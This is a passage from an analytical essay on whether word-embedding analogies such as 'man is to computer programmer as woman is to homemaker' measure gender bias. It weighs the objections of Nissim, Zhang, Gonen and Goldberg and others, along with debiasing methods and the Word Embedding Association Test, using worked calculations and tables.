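Some researchers have since begun to report results both with and without the exclusion rule. *Sentence Analogies* (2020), which extends the test from words to whole sentences, does this and warns that the rule may bias the results.

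### Does the rule force a stereotype?

The exclusion rule stops the program from returning "doctor" but still allows "physician", which means the same and has no obvious gender. So the rule doesn't force the program to return "nurse".

The debiasing results of Bolukbasi and colleagues give a rough idea of why "nurse" came first, since hard debiasing changed the answer for "he" and "she" to "physician". The exclusion rule was presumably the same both times, so the change came from the vectors. If the answers came from 3CosAdd, which fits the form of the question, it is possible to be more exact. The formula adds up a candidate's similarity to "doctor" and to "she" and subtracts its similarity to "he". Hard debiasing makes every neutral word equally similar to "she" and "he", so for these words the last two terms cancel and the formula picks whichever is most similar to "doctor". That word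 was "physician". In the original embedding, "nurse" probably came first because its lean towards "she" made up for being less similar to "doctor". (Debiasing also changes the similarities to "doctor" somewhat, so this is not a proof.)

A completion can therefore contain some information about gender, even with the rule in place. But that information is about "nurse" and "physician", while the example became famous as a comparison between "nurse" and "doctor". The program also returns a single word, without showing how narrowly that word outscored the others. The researcher also chooses the question, and people who look for sexism seldom ask "Woman is to doctor as man is to ?", which is an equally good question with a different answer.

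Researchers can also choose which answer to report. Nissim and colleagues found cases where researchers had passed over the top answer and reported a more offensive one from further down the list, such as in a 2019 study of racial and religious stereotypes by Manzini and colleagues. Nissim and colleagues ask anyone who reports the tenth answer to print the nine above it as well.

The objection therefore shows that single completions, including the one in the title of the 2016 paper, are not evidence that an embedding ranks a stereotyped job for women above the job in the question, because the program never compared the two. When it does compare them, it returns the job in the question almost regardless of what the embedding has learned.

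### The reply from pair generation

The crowd rated pairs that the generator found from "she" and "he" alone, not single completions. Chang pointed to this different algorithm in 2019 when he answered critics of 3CosAdd. His point was fair, and it also applies to criticism of the exclusion rule.

To score the pair "doctor" and "doctor", the program would have to subtract the vector for "doctor" from itself. The result is a vector of zeros, which has no direction, so its cosine with the she–he direction is undefined. In practice, as Nissim and colleagues note in a footnote, the code gives such a pair a score of 0, and it almost never ranks first. The generator looks for two different words that are related as "she" is to "he", so a word paired with itself isn't a candidate. One could call this another way of banning "doctor", but that would treat the generator as if it were answering a question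 about doctors rather than searching for pairs.

The generator's rules also do not guarantee a list full of stereotypes. After hard debiasing, the same rules produced a list in which workers judged only 6% of the pairs to be stereotyped, though that figure is poor evidence that the stereotypes were gone from the embedding.

Nissim and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the pair formula is "much less prone to subjective choices", because the researcher supplies two words instead of three and cannot steer the search towards doctors.

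Some of their objection still applies to the generated list, which cannot show a neutral word as neutral. If "architect" and "dentist" had no gender lean, they would be absent, and the program would fill their places with other pairs until it had 150. The denominator of the 19% therefore excludes neutral cases that might have balanced the stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues raise a separate objection, arguing that even the generated pairs were selected because of similarity.

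### Changing the threshold and the vocabulary

The generator also depends on the researchers' choice of distance threshold δ (set to 1 in 2016) and vocabulary (drawn from the 50,000 most frequent entries). Nissim and colleagues varied both for one question, "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", using the pair score to find the best partner for "doctor".

| Threshold δ | Top 10,000 entries | Top 50,000 entries | Top 100,000 entries | Top 500,000 or all 3 million entries |
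|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

The 2016 settings, a δ of 1.0 and 50,000 entries, give "midwife". A slightly smaller δ gives "nurse", and an even smaller one gives "doctors", which Nissim and colleagues consider "not biased at all". A researcher could therefore choose a setting to show either that the embedding was sexist or that it wasn't.

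A single fixed ranking accounts for all the answers, although they look erratic at first. δ and the vocabulary size determine which words are eligible, but they don't affect a pair's score. The six words in the table must rank in this order, from best to worst: nurse midwife, gynecologist, woman, midwife, nurse, doctors. Each cell contains the highest-ranked of these words that its settings allow.

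"Doctors", for example, has the lowest score of the six and is chosen only when δ is 0.8 and the vocabulary is small. A δ of 0.8 requires a cosine of at least 0.68 with "doctor", which excludes "nurse". Raising δ to 0.9 lowers the requirement to about 0.6 and allows "nurse". "Midwife" requires a δ of 1.0 and a vocabulary of more than 10,000 words. "Gynecologist" is close enough to "doctor" to qualify at any of these thresholds, but is so rare that it appears only when the vocabulary exceeds 50,000 words.

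So the association between "doctor" and each of these words is the same throughout the table. The search settings change only which word the researcher sees. "Doctors" at a threshold of 0.8 is weak evidence of neutrality, because "nurse" scores higher and the threshold hides it. "Midwife" at 1.0 doesn't settle how the embedding represents women in medicine either, because searching a set of more common or rarer words would have given a different answer.

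More extreme thresholds make the method useless. When Nissim and colleagues set δ to 0.5 or less and allowed input words, the answer was "doctor", presumably because no suitable word lies that close to "doctor" and all other words also score 0. At 1.5 or more, the answer was "she". The "woman" in the table is a similar failure, since "man is to doctor as woman is to woman" gives no information about medicine.

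The table is less damaging to the 2016 ratings than it may appear, because it uses the pair score to find a partner for a fixed word such as "doctor". Bolukbasi and colleagues instead used the score to generate a list of pairs. The score is also bad at finding a partner for a fixed word. On the standard test set, Nissim and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.06 from it with the original limits and 0.11 without them. They had expected low accuracy, since the score was not meant for questions with one right answer.

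Changing the settings can instead remove a pair from a generated list. A larger vocabulary might give "midwife" a better partner than "doctor", or it might add new pairs that push midwife and doctor off the end of the list. Pairs near the cutoff are especially likely to drop out. Midwife and doctor came 154th in the rebuilt list, just too low for a top 150.

The two 2016 studies offer a partial check, because Bolukbasi and colleagues used a broader vocabulary and a longer list of pairs for the workshop paper than for the conference paper. In both studies, workers judged surgeon and nurse, carpentry and sewing, and architect and interior designer to be stereotyped pairs. The most recognizable stereotypes therefore appeared despite a considerable change in vocabulary. It is harder to tell whether the overall share of stereotyped pairs also held up, because the two papers' percentages seem to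 measure different things.

Both studies set δ to 1, so they provide no such check on the threshold. Nissim and colleagues point out that δ is hard to tune because there is no set of correct answers to compare against. A researcher has to judge by eye whether a list of pairs looks good, and may favor the value that gives the most striking pairs. There is no sign that this happened in 2016. But a fraction such as 19% was measured with a particular δ, vocabulary and list length, and the two studies don't show how much it would change with other choices.

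The objection thus weakens the evidence from the ranked lists but does not refute it. It is a reason not to treat the percentage as a fixed property of the embedding, but it gives no reason to doubt that the embedding relates "nurse" to "surgeon" roughly as it relates "she" to "he", or that crowd workers recognized the stereotype.

Nissim and colleagues write that "embeddings do encode human biases", and their evidence includes the work of Garg and colleagues, who found that the gender leanings of occupations in the Google News embedding follow the crowd's stereotypes. They object that analogies have exaggerated some biases and may have hidden others. Their own reruns include an example of a hidden bias. When the input words are allowed as answers, 3CosAdd returns "doctor" and "computer programmer" for women as well as men, using the same vectors in which Garg and colleagues found the stereotypes.

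## The objection that analogies show word similarity, not gender

Nissim and colleagues object that the program could not return the job named in the question. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that the program returned "homemaker" because its vector is close to the vector for "computer programmer", and that gender played no part. They give the same explanation for generated pairs of the kind that crowd workers rated.

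### Where the programmer and homemaker example comes from

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave the example "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" in a workshop paper of June 2016, before using it in the title of their longer paper. The workshop paper listed it next to "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse" as a biased solution to an analogy puzzle. The example came from 3CosAdd, the standard completion formula, and not from the pair generator. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that replacing "man" and "woman" with the names John and Mary also gives "homemaker".

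There is no sign that any crowd worker rated the pair "computer programmer" and "homemaker". The vocabulary cutoff excluded "computer programmer" from the conference study, and the phrase does not appear in the published lists of votes from before or after debiasing. "Homemaker" appears once, in the list from after debiasing, paired with "housewife". Two of the ten workers called that pair a stereotype.

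The workshop study is harder to check because it used a broader vocabulary and includes only part of its list of 1,000 pairs. It does include the pairs that all ten workers marked as stereotypes, and programmer and homemaker is not among them. An explanation of the title example therefore does not explain the 19% unless it also applies to how the program generated pairs.

### How far the query moves

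The formula takes the vector for "computer programmer", subtracts "man" and adds "woman". If "man" and "woman" had the same vector, the two operations would cancel out and the query would still be "computer programmer". In the Google News embedding the two vectors are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, and each word is the other's nearest neighbor. Zhang and colleagues point out that for a question of the form "a is to b as c is to ?", the query b − a + c approaches b as c approaches a. The program excludes the input words from its answers, so it returns another word close to b.

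A limit does not say whether 0.77 is close enough for this to matter, but the size of the effect is easy to work out. For vectors of length 1,

‖woman − man‖² = 2 − 2 × 0.77 = 0.46

so the step from "man" to "woman" has a length of about 0.68. This is not a small step compared with a word vector of length 1. But it can only turn the query so far. The angle between the query and "computer programmer" is widest when the step is at right angles to the query, and in that case

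cos(query, computer programmer) = √(1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.73

The cosine cannot be lower than this, whatever direction the step takes. Zhang and colleagues drew 100,000 random word pairs from the embedding and found a mean cosine of 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The query therefore stays much closer to "computer programmer" than a random word would be.

"Homemaker" has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with "computer programmer", more than three standard deviations above the random mean. Zhang and colleagues see no obvious linguistic relationship between the two, and since neither is common in the vocabulary, they attribute the similarity to noise. But there may be a linguistic explanation. Both terms describe what a person does, and a news article might use either one after somebody's name, which would be enough to give them similar surrounding words.

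### Apples and other plurals

Zhang and colleagues also show that the step from "man" to "woman" can produce answers that have nothing to do with gender. For "man is to apple as woman is to ?", the program returns "apples". They then took 550 word pairs from the standard analogy test set, leaving out the family category because its pairs differ in gender. For each pair, they asked "man is to x as woman is to ?". The program returned the other word for 22% of all the pairs and 76% of the plural pairs.

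Linzen made the general form of this objection in 2016, using embeddings trained on Wikipedia and other web text. He compared the full formula with a baseline that ignores the first two words of the question and returns the nearest neighbour of the third. The baseline solved 70% of the plurals. When Linzen subtracted the step he should have added, the program still got 45% of them right. If the method only measures whether the steps match, reversing the questions should not affect accuracy, but accuracy on common capitals fell from 90% to 53%. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), which connects research on analogy in cognitive science and language processing, still cites Linzen's finding that the method tends to return a word from the question.

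Averaged over all categories, Linzen's baseline solved about 24% of the questions in one of his embeddings, against 60% for the full formula. The 24% is close to Zhang and colleagues' 22%, though the match may be partly coincidence because the embeddings and the averaging differ. Still, the step from "man" to "woman" seems to have done about as well on Zhang and colleagues' word pairs as no step at all.

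That is to be expected for these words. The test set consists of pairs such as countries and their currencies, adjectives and their adverbs, and verbs in different tenses. Few of the words near "apple" lean strongly towards "woman" or "man", so adding a gender step has little effect. Occupations are different because some of their neighbours do lean towards one or the other. Linzen's full formula beat his baselines in every category, so adding a step usually helps when it is relevant to the question.

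### Why this neighbour?

Since the formula adds up cosines, it is possible to separate the part played by similarity from the part played by gender. A candidate answer d gets the score

cos(d, computer programmer) + [cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man)]

The first term is d's similarity to the starting word. The bracket is d's lean towards "woman", and gender enters the comparison only there. *Analogies minus analogy test* similarly splits an ordinary analogy's score into a term for the similarity of the two words and a term for how well the steps match.

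Leans are small. Zhang and colleagues calculated them for 48,088 common words with each of ten gender pairs and found a standard deviation of 0.053 around a mean of almost zero. Even the word "woman" has a lean of only 0.23, which is its cosine with itself (1) minus its cosine with "man" (0.77). A typical unrelated word has a cosine of 0.13 to "computer programmer", which is 0.37 lower than that of "homemaker", and its lean can't realistically make up the difference. So the similarity argument does explain why the answer was a neighbour of "computer programmer".

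Word similarity alone does not explain why the answer was "homemaker". Its cosine of 0.50 with "computer programmer" is high compared with random words but low compared with closely related ones, since the 550 test pairs have a mean of 0.62. As with "apples", similarity alone should have favoured something like "computer programmers". If that plural has a cosine of 0.62 with the singular and no gender lean, "homemaker" needs a lean of more than 0.12 to rank above it, which is over twice the standard deviation and more than half the lean of "woman".

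"Homemaker" probably leans towards "woman". It came first in the 2016 list of occupations closest to "she". Results can change with the gender pair, so closeness to "she" is not quite the same as a lean towards "woman", but it would be odd if the most extreme word on the list had no such lean. Most plausibly, similarity narrowed the candidates to a few words and gender determined which of them came first. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the analogy "is not due to gender bias" accounts only for the role of similarity.

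Another reason they doubt the second half is that the difference between "man" and "woman" may not represent gender at all. Embeddings were not designed to have such regularities, and the same difference turned "apple" into "apples". But another of their own measurements counts against this doubt. The differences within the ten gender pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", had a mean cosine of 0.50 with one another. For differences between randomly chosen words, the mean was 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The gender pairs clearly have something in common, and gender is the obvious candidate.

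The title analogy depended on the similarity between "homemaker" and the job as well as on the lean, which reflects a general association between women and housework. In the formula, the lean gives "homemaker" the same advantage whichever job is in the question, so "homemaker" can come first only if it is also similar enough to that job.

The analogy also contains less information about programmers than people tend to read into it, because the score doesn't include the gender lean of "computer programmer". Bolukbasi and colleagues report separately that the phrase is closer to "he", but the program would rank the candidates the same way if it were closer to "she", provided that their similarities to the phrase stayed the same. A reader who concludes from the completion that the embedding treats programming as men's work is relying on the question, which already pairs "man" with "computer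 programmer".

### Can similarity itself be gendered?

Zhang and colleagues treat similarity and gender as competing explanations. In some cases they overlap, because two words can be similar partly through a shared association with women or men. If g is the gender direction, with length 1, the cosine of two words w and v is

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + the similarity in all other directions

The first product is positive when both words lean toward the same gender, which raises their similarity. Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated how much of a similarity comes from gender by removing the g component from both vectors, rescaling them and measuring how far the cosine fell. They attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender, and 38% of that between "homemaker" and "softball". So even if a program returned "receptionist" because it is similar to "softball", the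 result could still reflect a gender stereotype.

This reply does not work for the title example. "Homemaker" leans towards "she" and "computer programmer" towards "he", so the product of their gender components is negative, and gender makes the two slightly less similar. Zhang and colleagues are probably right that the cosine of 0.50 comes from something other than gender.

Asking the question in reverse, as "woman is to computer programmer as man is to ?", would help to settle how much the gender lean contributed. By the same calculation, the query would stay as near to "computer programmer", but the lean of each candidate would change sign. If "homemaker" still came first, similarity would be enough to explain the result. Zhang and colleagues do not report this test. Trying John and Mary, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, cannot replace it, because both explanations predict that "homemaker"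 will rank high with another gender pair in the same order.

### Does the argument reach the generated pairs?

The 19% depends on pair generation, where the similarity argument is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as finding pairs for which ‖x − y‖ = 1, or a cosine of exactly 0.5. They conclude that it is "simply returning word pairs with a high similarity", because it forces this similarity on each pair and because "she" and "he" are also similar, with a cosine of 0.61.

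The threshold is a maximum distance, so the cosine can be anything from 0.5 upwards. The description gets this wrong, but a more important problem is that it omits the next step, in which the program ranks the eligible pairs by how closely their difference points in the she–he direction. If the threshold were an exact distance, every eligible pair would be equally similar, and similarity could not explain why one pair ranked above another.

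When "he" and "she" are close together, the step between them is short, which keeps the query in the completion formula near its starting word. Their closeness does not affect the pair score in this way, because the score does not depend on the step's length and would be the same if the step were ten times as long.

If cosines followed a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues found for random words, about one pair in 2,500 would reach the threshold of 0.5. The 2016 vocabulary contained almost 700 million ordered pairs, so by this rough estimate more than a quarter of a million would pass. The true number is probably higher, since vocabularies contain many clusters of related words. The program kept only 150. Similarity explains why the partner of "surgeon" is another medical job, but direction determined which of the many similar pairs the program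 kept.

"Programmer" and "homemaker" would have been a borderline pair even with a larger vocabulary. A cosine of 0.50 corresponds to a distance of 1.00, which is exactly the threshold, so whether the pair qualifies depends on the next decimal place. When Nissim and colleagues used the pair score to find a partner for "computer programmer" in the full vocabulary, they got "schoolteacher". Either "homemaker" fell just outside the threshold or "schoolteacher" was better aligned with the gender step.

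Later researchers have also used direction without searching for neighbours. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) describes one such test, SemBias. Each question supplies four word pairs, which may be definitional, stereotyped or neutral, and the program picks the pair whose difference has the highest cosine with "he" minus "she". The two words in a pair do not have to be similar, and a neutral pair can win. Because people must write and label the pairs beforehand, the test cannot find an association that its designers had not thought of.

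## The view that bias is real but analogies are the wrong measure

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, computer scientists at Bar-Ilan University, accept that word embeddings are biased, but think that researchers have measured the bias in the wrong way. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), they argue that it lies in which words cluster together. "Nurse" is close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and it can stay close to them even if none of these words is still closer to "she" than to "he". A debiasing method can therefore remove stereotyped analogies and leave most of the bias. Gonen and Goldberg call such analogies "party tricks" and worry more that a program that screens CVs could learn to prefer men by relying on words that tend to appear in men's CVs, without ever using "he" or "she".

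The argument follows from how hard debiasing works, since the method changes neutral words only along the gender direction. Suppose that "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.50, and that each has a component of 0.3 towards "she" (the numbers are invented). Gender then contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the cosine. Once the method has removed that part and scaled the vectors back to length 1, the cosine is

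(0.50 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.45

Neither word leans towards "she" any more, but they are almost as close to each other as before. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this effect indirect bias and estimated it for pairs such as "receptionist" and "softball". Gonen and Goldberg point out that Bolukbasi and colleagues did not measure how much of it remained after debiasing.

### Clusters, neighbours and a classifier

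Gonen and Goldberg tested two debiased embeddings, the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had created GN-GloVe in 2018 by changing the GloVe training program to concentrate information about gender in the last number of each vector, which users can drop. Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition and labelled the others male or female according to which gender they leaned toward in the ordinary embedding. They then checked how well the debiased vectors still matched those labels.

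For the clustering test, they took the 500 words that had leaned most female (including "petite", "bra" and "sassy") and the 500 that had leaned most male (including "rookie", "burly" and "hero"). K-means, a standard clustering program, divided the 1,000 words into two groups without using the labels. For the classifier test, they took the 5,000 words with the strongest leans, half from each side, trained a program on 1,000 of them and used it to predict the gender of the other 4,000. Random guessing would get about 50% right in both tests.

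They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own original lean. They did the same for the occupations listed in the 2016 study.

| Test | Google News | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
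| Correlation between lean and neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, for occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Hard debiasing raised the classifier's error rate from under 2% to 11%. But the classifier still got 89% of the words right, so the debiased vectors retain plenty of information about gender. The near-perfect scores before debiasing mean less, because the labels came from the same vectors.

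The clustering test covers only extreme cases, 1,000 words that make up less than 4% of the 26,189 in the hard-debiased vocabulary. The occupations are a better guide to ordinary words, and their correlation fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

The associations that remain after debiasing may not all be stereotypes. The words labelled male include "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery", and those labelled female include "breastfeeding", "diets" and "sew". A program that separated sport from clothing and family life would get many of the labels right. Gonen and Goldberg could answer that a program for screening CVs might still do harm by treating sports vocabulary as a sign of a good candidate. But they did not build such a program, and no crowd judged whether people think of knee surgery as male. Their experiments are strong evidence that associations with gender survive debiasing, but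 they do not show how many of those associations people would recognise as stereotypes, which is what the crowd ratings were meant to measure.

A more recent study supports them on the main point. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) found the main directions in which the differences within definitional pairs vary, and removed one or more of them from GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings. Removing the first direction almost eliminated the neutral words' lean, as the algebra would suggest. Bias on the association test described below fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as they removed more directions. Removing more directions also has a drawback, because each removal moved the vectors further from their original positions and changed more of their nearest neighbours.

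### What the fall in stereotyped pairs can show

The drop in the crowd's figure from 19% to 6% and the clustering program's 92.5% can both be right. The pair generator ranks words by the she–he direction, which debiasing had removed from the neutral words. The clustering program, k-means, compares whole vectors, and debiasing had left most of each vector unchanged.

The fall in stereotyped pairs is therefore evidence that a program comparing "nurse" or "surgeon" directly with "she" and "he" should give less stereotyped results after debiasing. It is little evidence about a program that compares "nurse" with "receptionist", or that learns from examples containing both. The crowd workers could not have noticed the surviving clusters, because the generator only gave them pairs whose two words differed in gender. Two words that share a stereotype, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", match "she"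 and "he" poorly and would not normally reach the list.

### A test that needs no raters

The main alternative to rated analogies is the Word Embedding Association Test. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, using cosine similarity instead of the speed at which people sort words.

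The test needs four lists of words. Two contain target words, such as mathematics words (X) and arts words (Y). The other two contain attribute words, such as male words (A) and female words (B). For each target word w, the program calculates

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

It then compares the two target lists:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

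The result, d, is the effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The following example uses invented cosines and only two words in each list.

| Target word | Average cosine with "he" and "man" | Average cosine with "she" and "woman" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| algebra | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| geometry | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| poetry | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| dance | 0.11 | 0.21 | −0.10 |

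The mathematics words average 0.04 and the arts words −0.08, a difference of 0.12. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.063, so d is 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. To test whether such a result could be due to chance, the program regroups the target words in every possible way and counts how often a regrouping gives a larger difference. Four words allow only six groupings, which is far too few for this test. The published gender tests use eight words in each list, which allows 12,870 groupings.

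The effect size, d, is relative. If every mathematics word leaned slightly towards "she" and every arts word leaned strongly towards "she", d would still be large and positive. The test can show that an embedding associates mathematics with men more than it associates the arts with men, but not that it associates mathematics with men more than with women.

### Psychology and job statistics as outside standards

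Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on a GloVe embedding of web text, using word lists from published psychology experiments. They found every association they looked for. Four of the results appear below, next to those from the original experiments on people.

| Association | People tested | Effect in people | Effect in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
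| Men's names with career, women's names with family | about 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female words | about 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science with male words, arts with female words | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 |

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the embedding's numbers directly with people's, because their "subjects" are words. The numbers therefore don't show that the embedding is more biased about careers than people are, but the direction of each effect can usefully be compared. Psychologists had written the word lists and found the associations in people years before anyone tried them on an embedding, so the researchers could not choose the words to suit the answer. In the 2016 studies, by contrast, people judged the associations only after a program had produced them.

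The other outside standard is employment. Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly 50 occupation words leaned towards female words and compared this with the proportion of women in each occupation, using US labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90. But an embedding that reproduces facts about the workforce may be accurate rather than prejudiced, and Caliskan and colleagues call this kind of association "veridical". In Garg and colleagues' comparison, crowd ratings predicted the gender leanings of occupation words better than the proportion of women did. Job statistics are therefore a good check that an embedding's gender associations are not just noise, but they are a poor substitute for asking people what the stereotypes are.

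### Somebody still has to choose the words

Without raters, human judgement enters earlier, when somebody writes the word lists. The full lists are in a preprint by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016). The science words include "Einstein" and "NASA", and the arts words include "Shakespeare", so each list contains a famous man. The researchers also had to edit the labour statistics, because the embedding had no vectors for phrases. They shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer", for example, and dropped occupations that they could not shorten this way.

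Gonen and Goldberg also had to choose words when they ran three of the gender tests on the debiased embeddings. They replaced the gendered words in the original mathematics and science tests, such as "girl" and "brother", with first names, because the debiasing methods already handled explicitly gendered words well. The hard-debiased embedding still gave significant results, with p-values of 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The choice of words can change the result. Hard debiasing puts neutral words at equal distances from the two words in an explicitly gendered pair, so the mathematics and science tests would probably have found little with the original words.

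Crowds sometimes help write the lists as well. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated a study by Maria Antoniak and David Mimno, who had collected 178 word lists from eighteen much-cited papers on bias. The lists came from psychology, dictionaries, census data, other researchers, crowd workers or the researchers themselves, and the measured bias varied with the list. Swinger and colleagues left much of the choice to a program, but they still paid crowd workers to judge the output, including how offensive it was.

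The test also assumes that cosine similarity is a fair measure of association. In some embeddings all the vectors point in roughly similar directions, which distorts the cosines. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) corrected for this in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* by rescaling the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. They ran ten standard association tests on seven models before and after the correction, and 22 of the 70 results lost or gained statistical significance. In the Google News embedding, the link between men's names and careers hardly changed (1.89 before, 1.81 after), but the mathematics and science results were no longer significant.

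Those two losses are not conclusive, because it is hard to say whether the original or the corrected vectors are more accurate. The Google News vectors were already spread fairly evenly, with an average cosine of only 0.059 between random words, and the correction made them slightly better on one word-similarity test and slightly worse on another. The association between careers and men's names looks solid, but the evidence on mathematics and science is weaker than the 2017 paper suggested.

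### A criticism of the test and a partial defence of debiasing

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that the association test systematically overestimates bias, partly because of word frequency. In word2vec and GloVe, a vector's length depends partly on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides by that length. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2, and its dot products with "masculine" and "feminine" are both 2, meaning that the text associates it equally with each. If the vectors for "masculine" and "feminine" have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 2 / (2 × 4) = 0.25 and 2 / (2 × 5) = 0.20, and the test shows a male lean that is not in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues grant that this matters little for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which are about equally common. It could matter more for lists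 of pleasant and unpleasant words.

"Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations" shows that the Word Embedding Association Test can be rigged through the choice of attribute words. "Door" scores as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are "man" and "woman". The effect size is 2, the maximum, in both cases.

This demonstration is less damaging than it looks because every list in it contains only one word. With one target word on each side, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, no matter how small the difference. The p-value can only be 0 or 0.5 because there are only two ways to group two words. Lists of eight words do not have this problem. But the example still shows that a researcher who can choose the words freely has a lot of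 control over the result, which is a good reason to use lists from earlier studies.

On debiasing, Ethayarajh and colleagues partly defend the 2016 method. They treat an embedding as a compressed table of how often words occur together, and call a word unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if its entries for the two are equal. Removing the direction man − woman from a word's vector w makes its product with that difference zero, so

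w · man = w · woman

If the embedding reproduces the table perfectly, these products correspond to the table's entries, so those entries are now equal too. The debiased vector is then the one the program would have learned from text in which the word appeared equally with "man" and "woman".

The proof holds only if researchers remove every direction that the defining word pairs span and leave the vectors at their original lengths. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled all the vectors to length 1 and then removed one direction that summarised ten pairs, so the proof does not strictly apply to the embedding that the crowd judged. The proof also covers only the pairs that define the removed directions. A word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policeman" or "policewoman", because the difference between the vectors in one pair can differ from that in the other. Ethayarajh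 and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still sort words by gender.

They also object to testing debiasing by generating a new list of analogies, which they call "unorthodox". A new list doesn't show what happened to the earlier analogies, so they tracked known analogies in a Wikipedia embedding instead. When they exempted the words that Bolukbasi and colleagues had classed as gender-specific, only 16.5% of the strong appropriate analogies remained after debiasing, compared with 80.0% of the strong biased ones. The cause was the list of exempt words, which included "wolf cub" but left out "godfather". With their own method of choosing which words to debias, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones remained.

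The 80.0% figure probably doesn't apply to the Google News embedding. Two stereotyped pairs, salesperson–salesman and diva–superstar, appeared on the crowd's lists for that embedding both before and after debiasing, with seven stereotype votes each time. But midwife–doctor, sewing–carpentry and many others were no longer on the list after debiasing. The result is better evidence that the choice of exempt words can determine whether debiasing works.

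Ethayarajh and colleagues propose their own measure, the product of a word's vector and the gender direction. It avoids dividing by the lengths of the attribute words' vectors, and it let them compare the embedding with the text it came from. Across 68 stereotyped words, the average gender association was 0.253 in the text and 0.450 in the embedding. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, it was nearly the same in both (0.125 and 0.119). The embedding had therefore exaggerated stereotypes without making most words more gendered. However, they used the biased analogies from the 2016 study to decide which words counted as stereotyped, so crowd workers' judgements presumably shaped this measurement too.

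### Analogies in recent work

Some researchers now use analogies to check that an embedding still works after debiasing. Kocadag, Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias*, removed directions for warmth and competence, two qualities psychologists use to describe stereotypes of social groups. They then tested the embeddings on analogies, counting the expected answer, its plural or a synonym as correct. A high score means that the embedding has kept relations between words, but it is not evidence for or against bias.

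The scores were low, about 2% to 6% for word2vec and 8% to 25% for GloVe. In a separate check, debiasing left the groups in much the same order of similarity to words for warmth and competence, with rank correlations of 0.86 or higher in every embedding. Kocadag and colleagues call analogy completion a brittle probe. They had also paired many of the terms at random, which may have made sensible answers harder to find.

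Reviews of older work also still use analogies to measure debiasing. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) reports that hard debiasing did better than soft debiasing at analogy generation, and that a later method, RAN-Debias, improved on GN-GloVe by 21.4% on gender-related analogies.

Recent papers still cite the analogy in the 2016 paper's title as proof of bias. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, cite "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" as a stereotype that Bolukbasi and colleagues showed word2vec had captured. Their own experiments don't use analogies, but test whether a Dutch language model represents a plumber as female after reading "she is a plumber". Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, give the example as an equation,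 in which "homemaker" is approximately equal to "computer programmer" minus "man" plus "woman". They argue that what counts as bias varies from person to person, and let users choose how much to remove. But the equation is misleading, because the word nearest to that sum is "computer programmer" itself, as Nissim and colleagues found.

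## What the crowd ratings measure

The appendix to the longer 2016 paper prints the questionnaires and the ten workers' votes for almost every generated pair. Readers can use these to recount the results, estimate how much the workers agreed, and consider how they understood the question.

### Recounting the votes

Bolukbasi and colleagues define a majority of the ten workers as "5 or more" and report that a majority rated 29 of the 150 pairs as stereotypes. The published table lists 148 pairs, of which 38 have five or more stereotype votes and exactly 29 have six or more.

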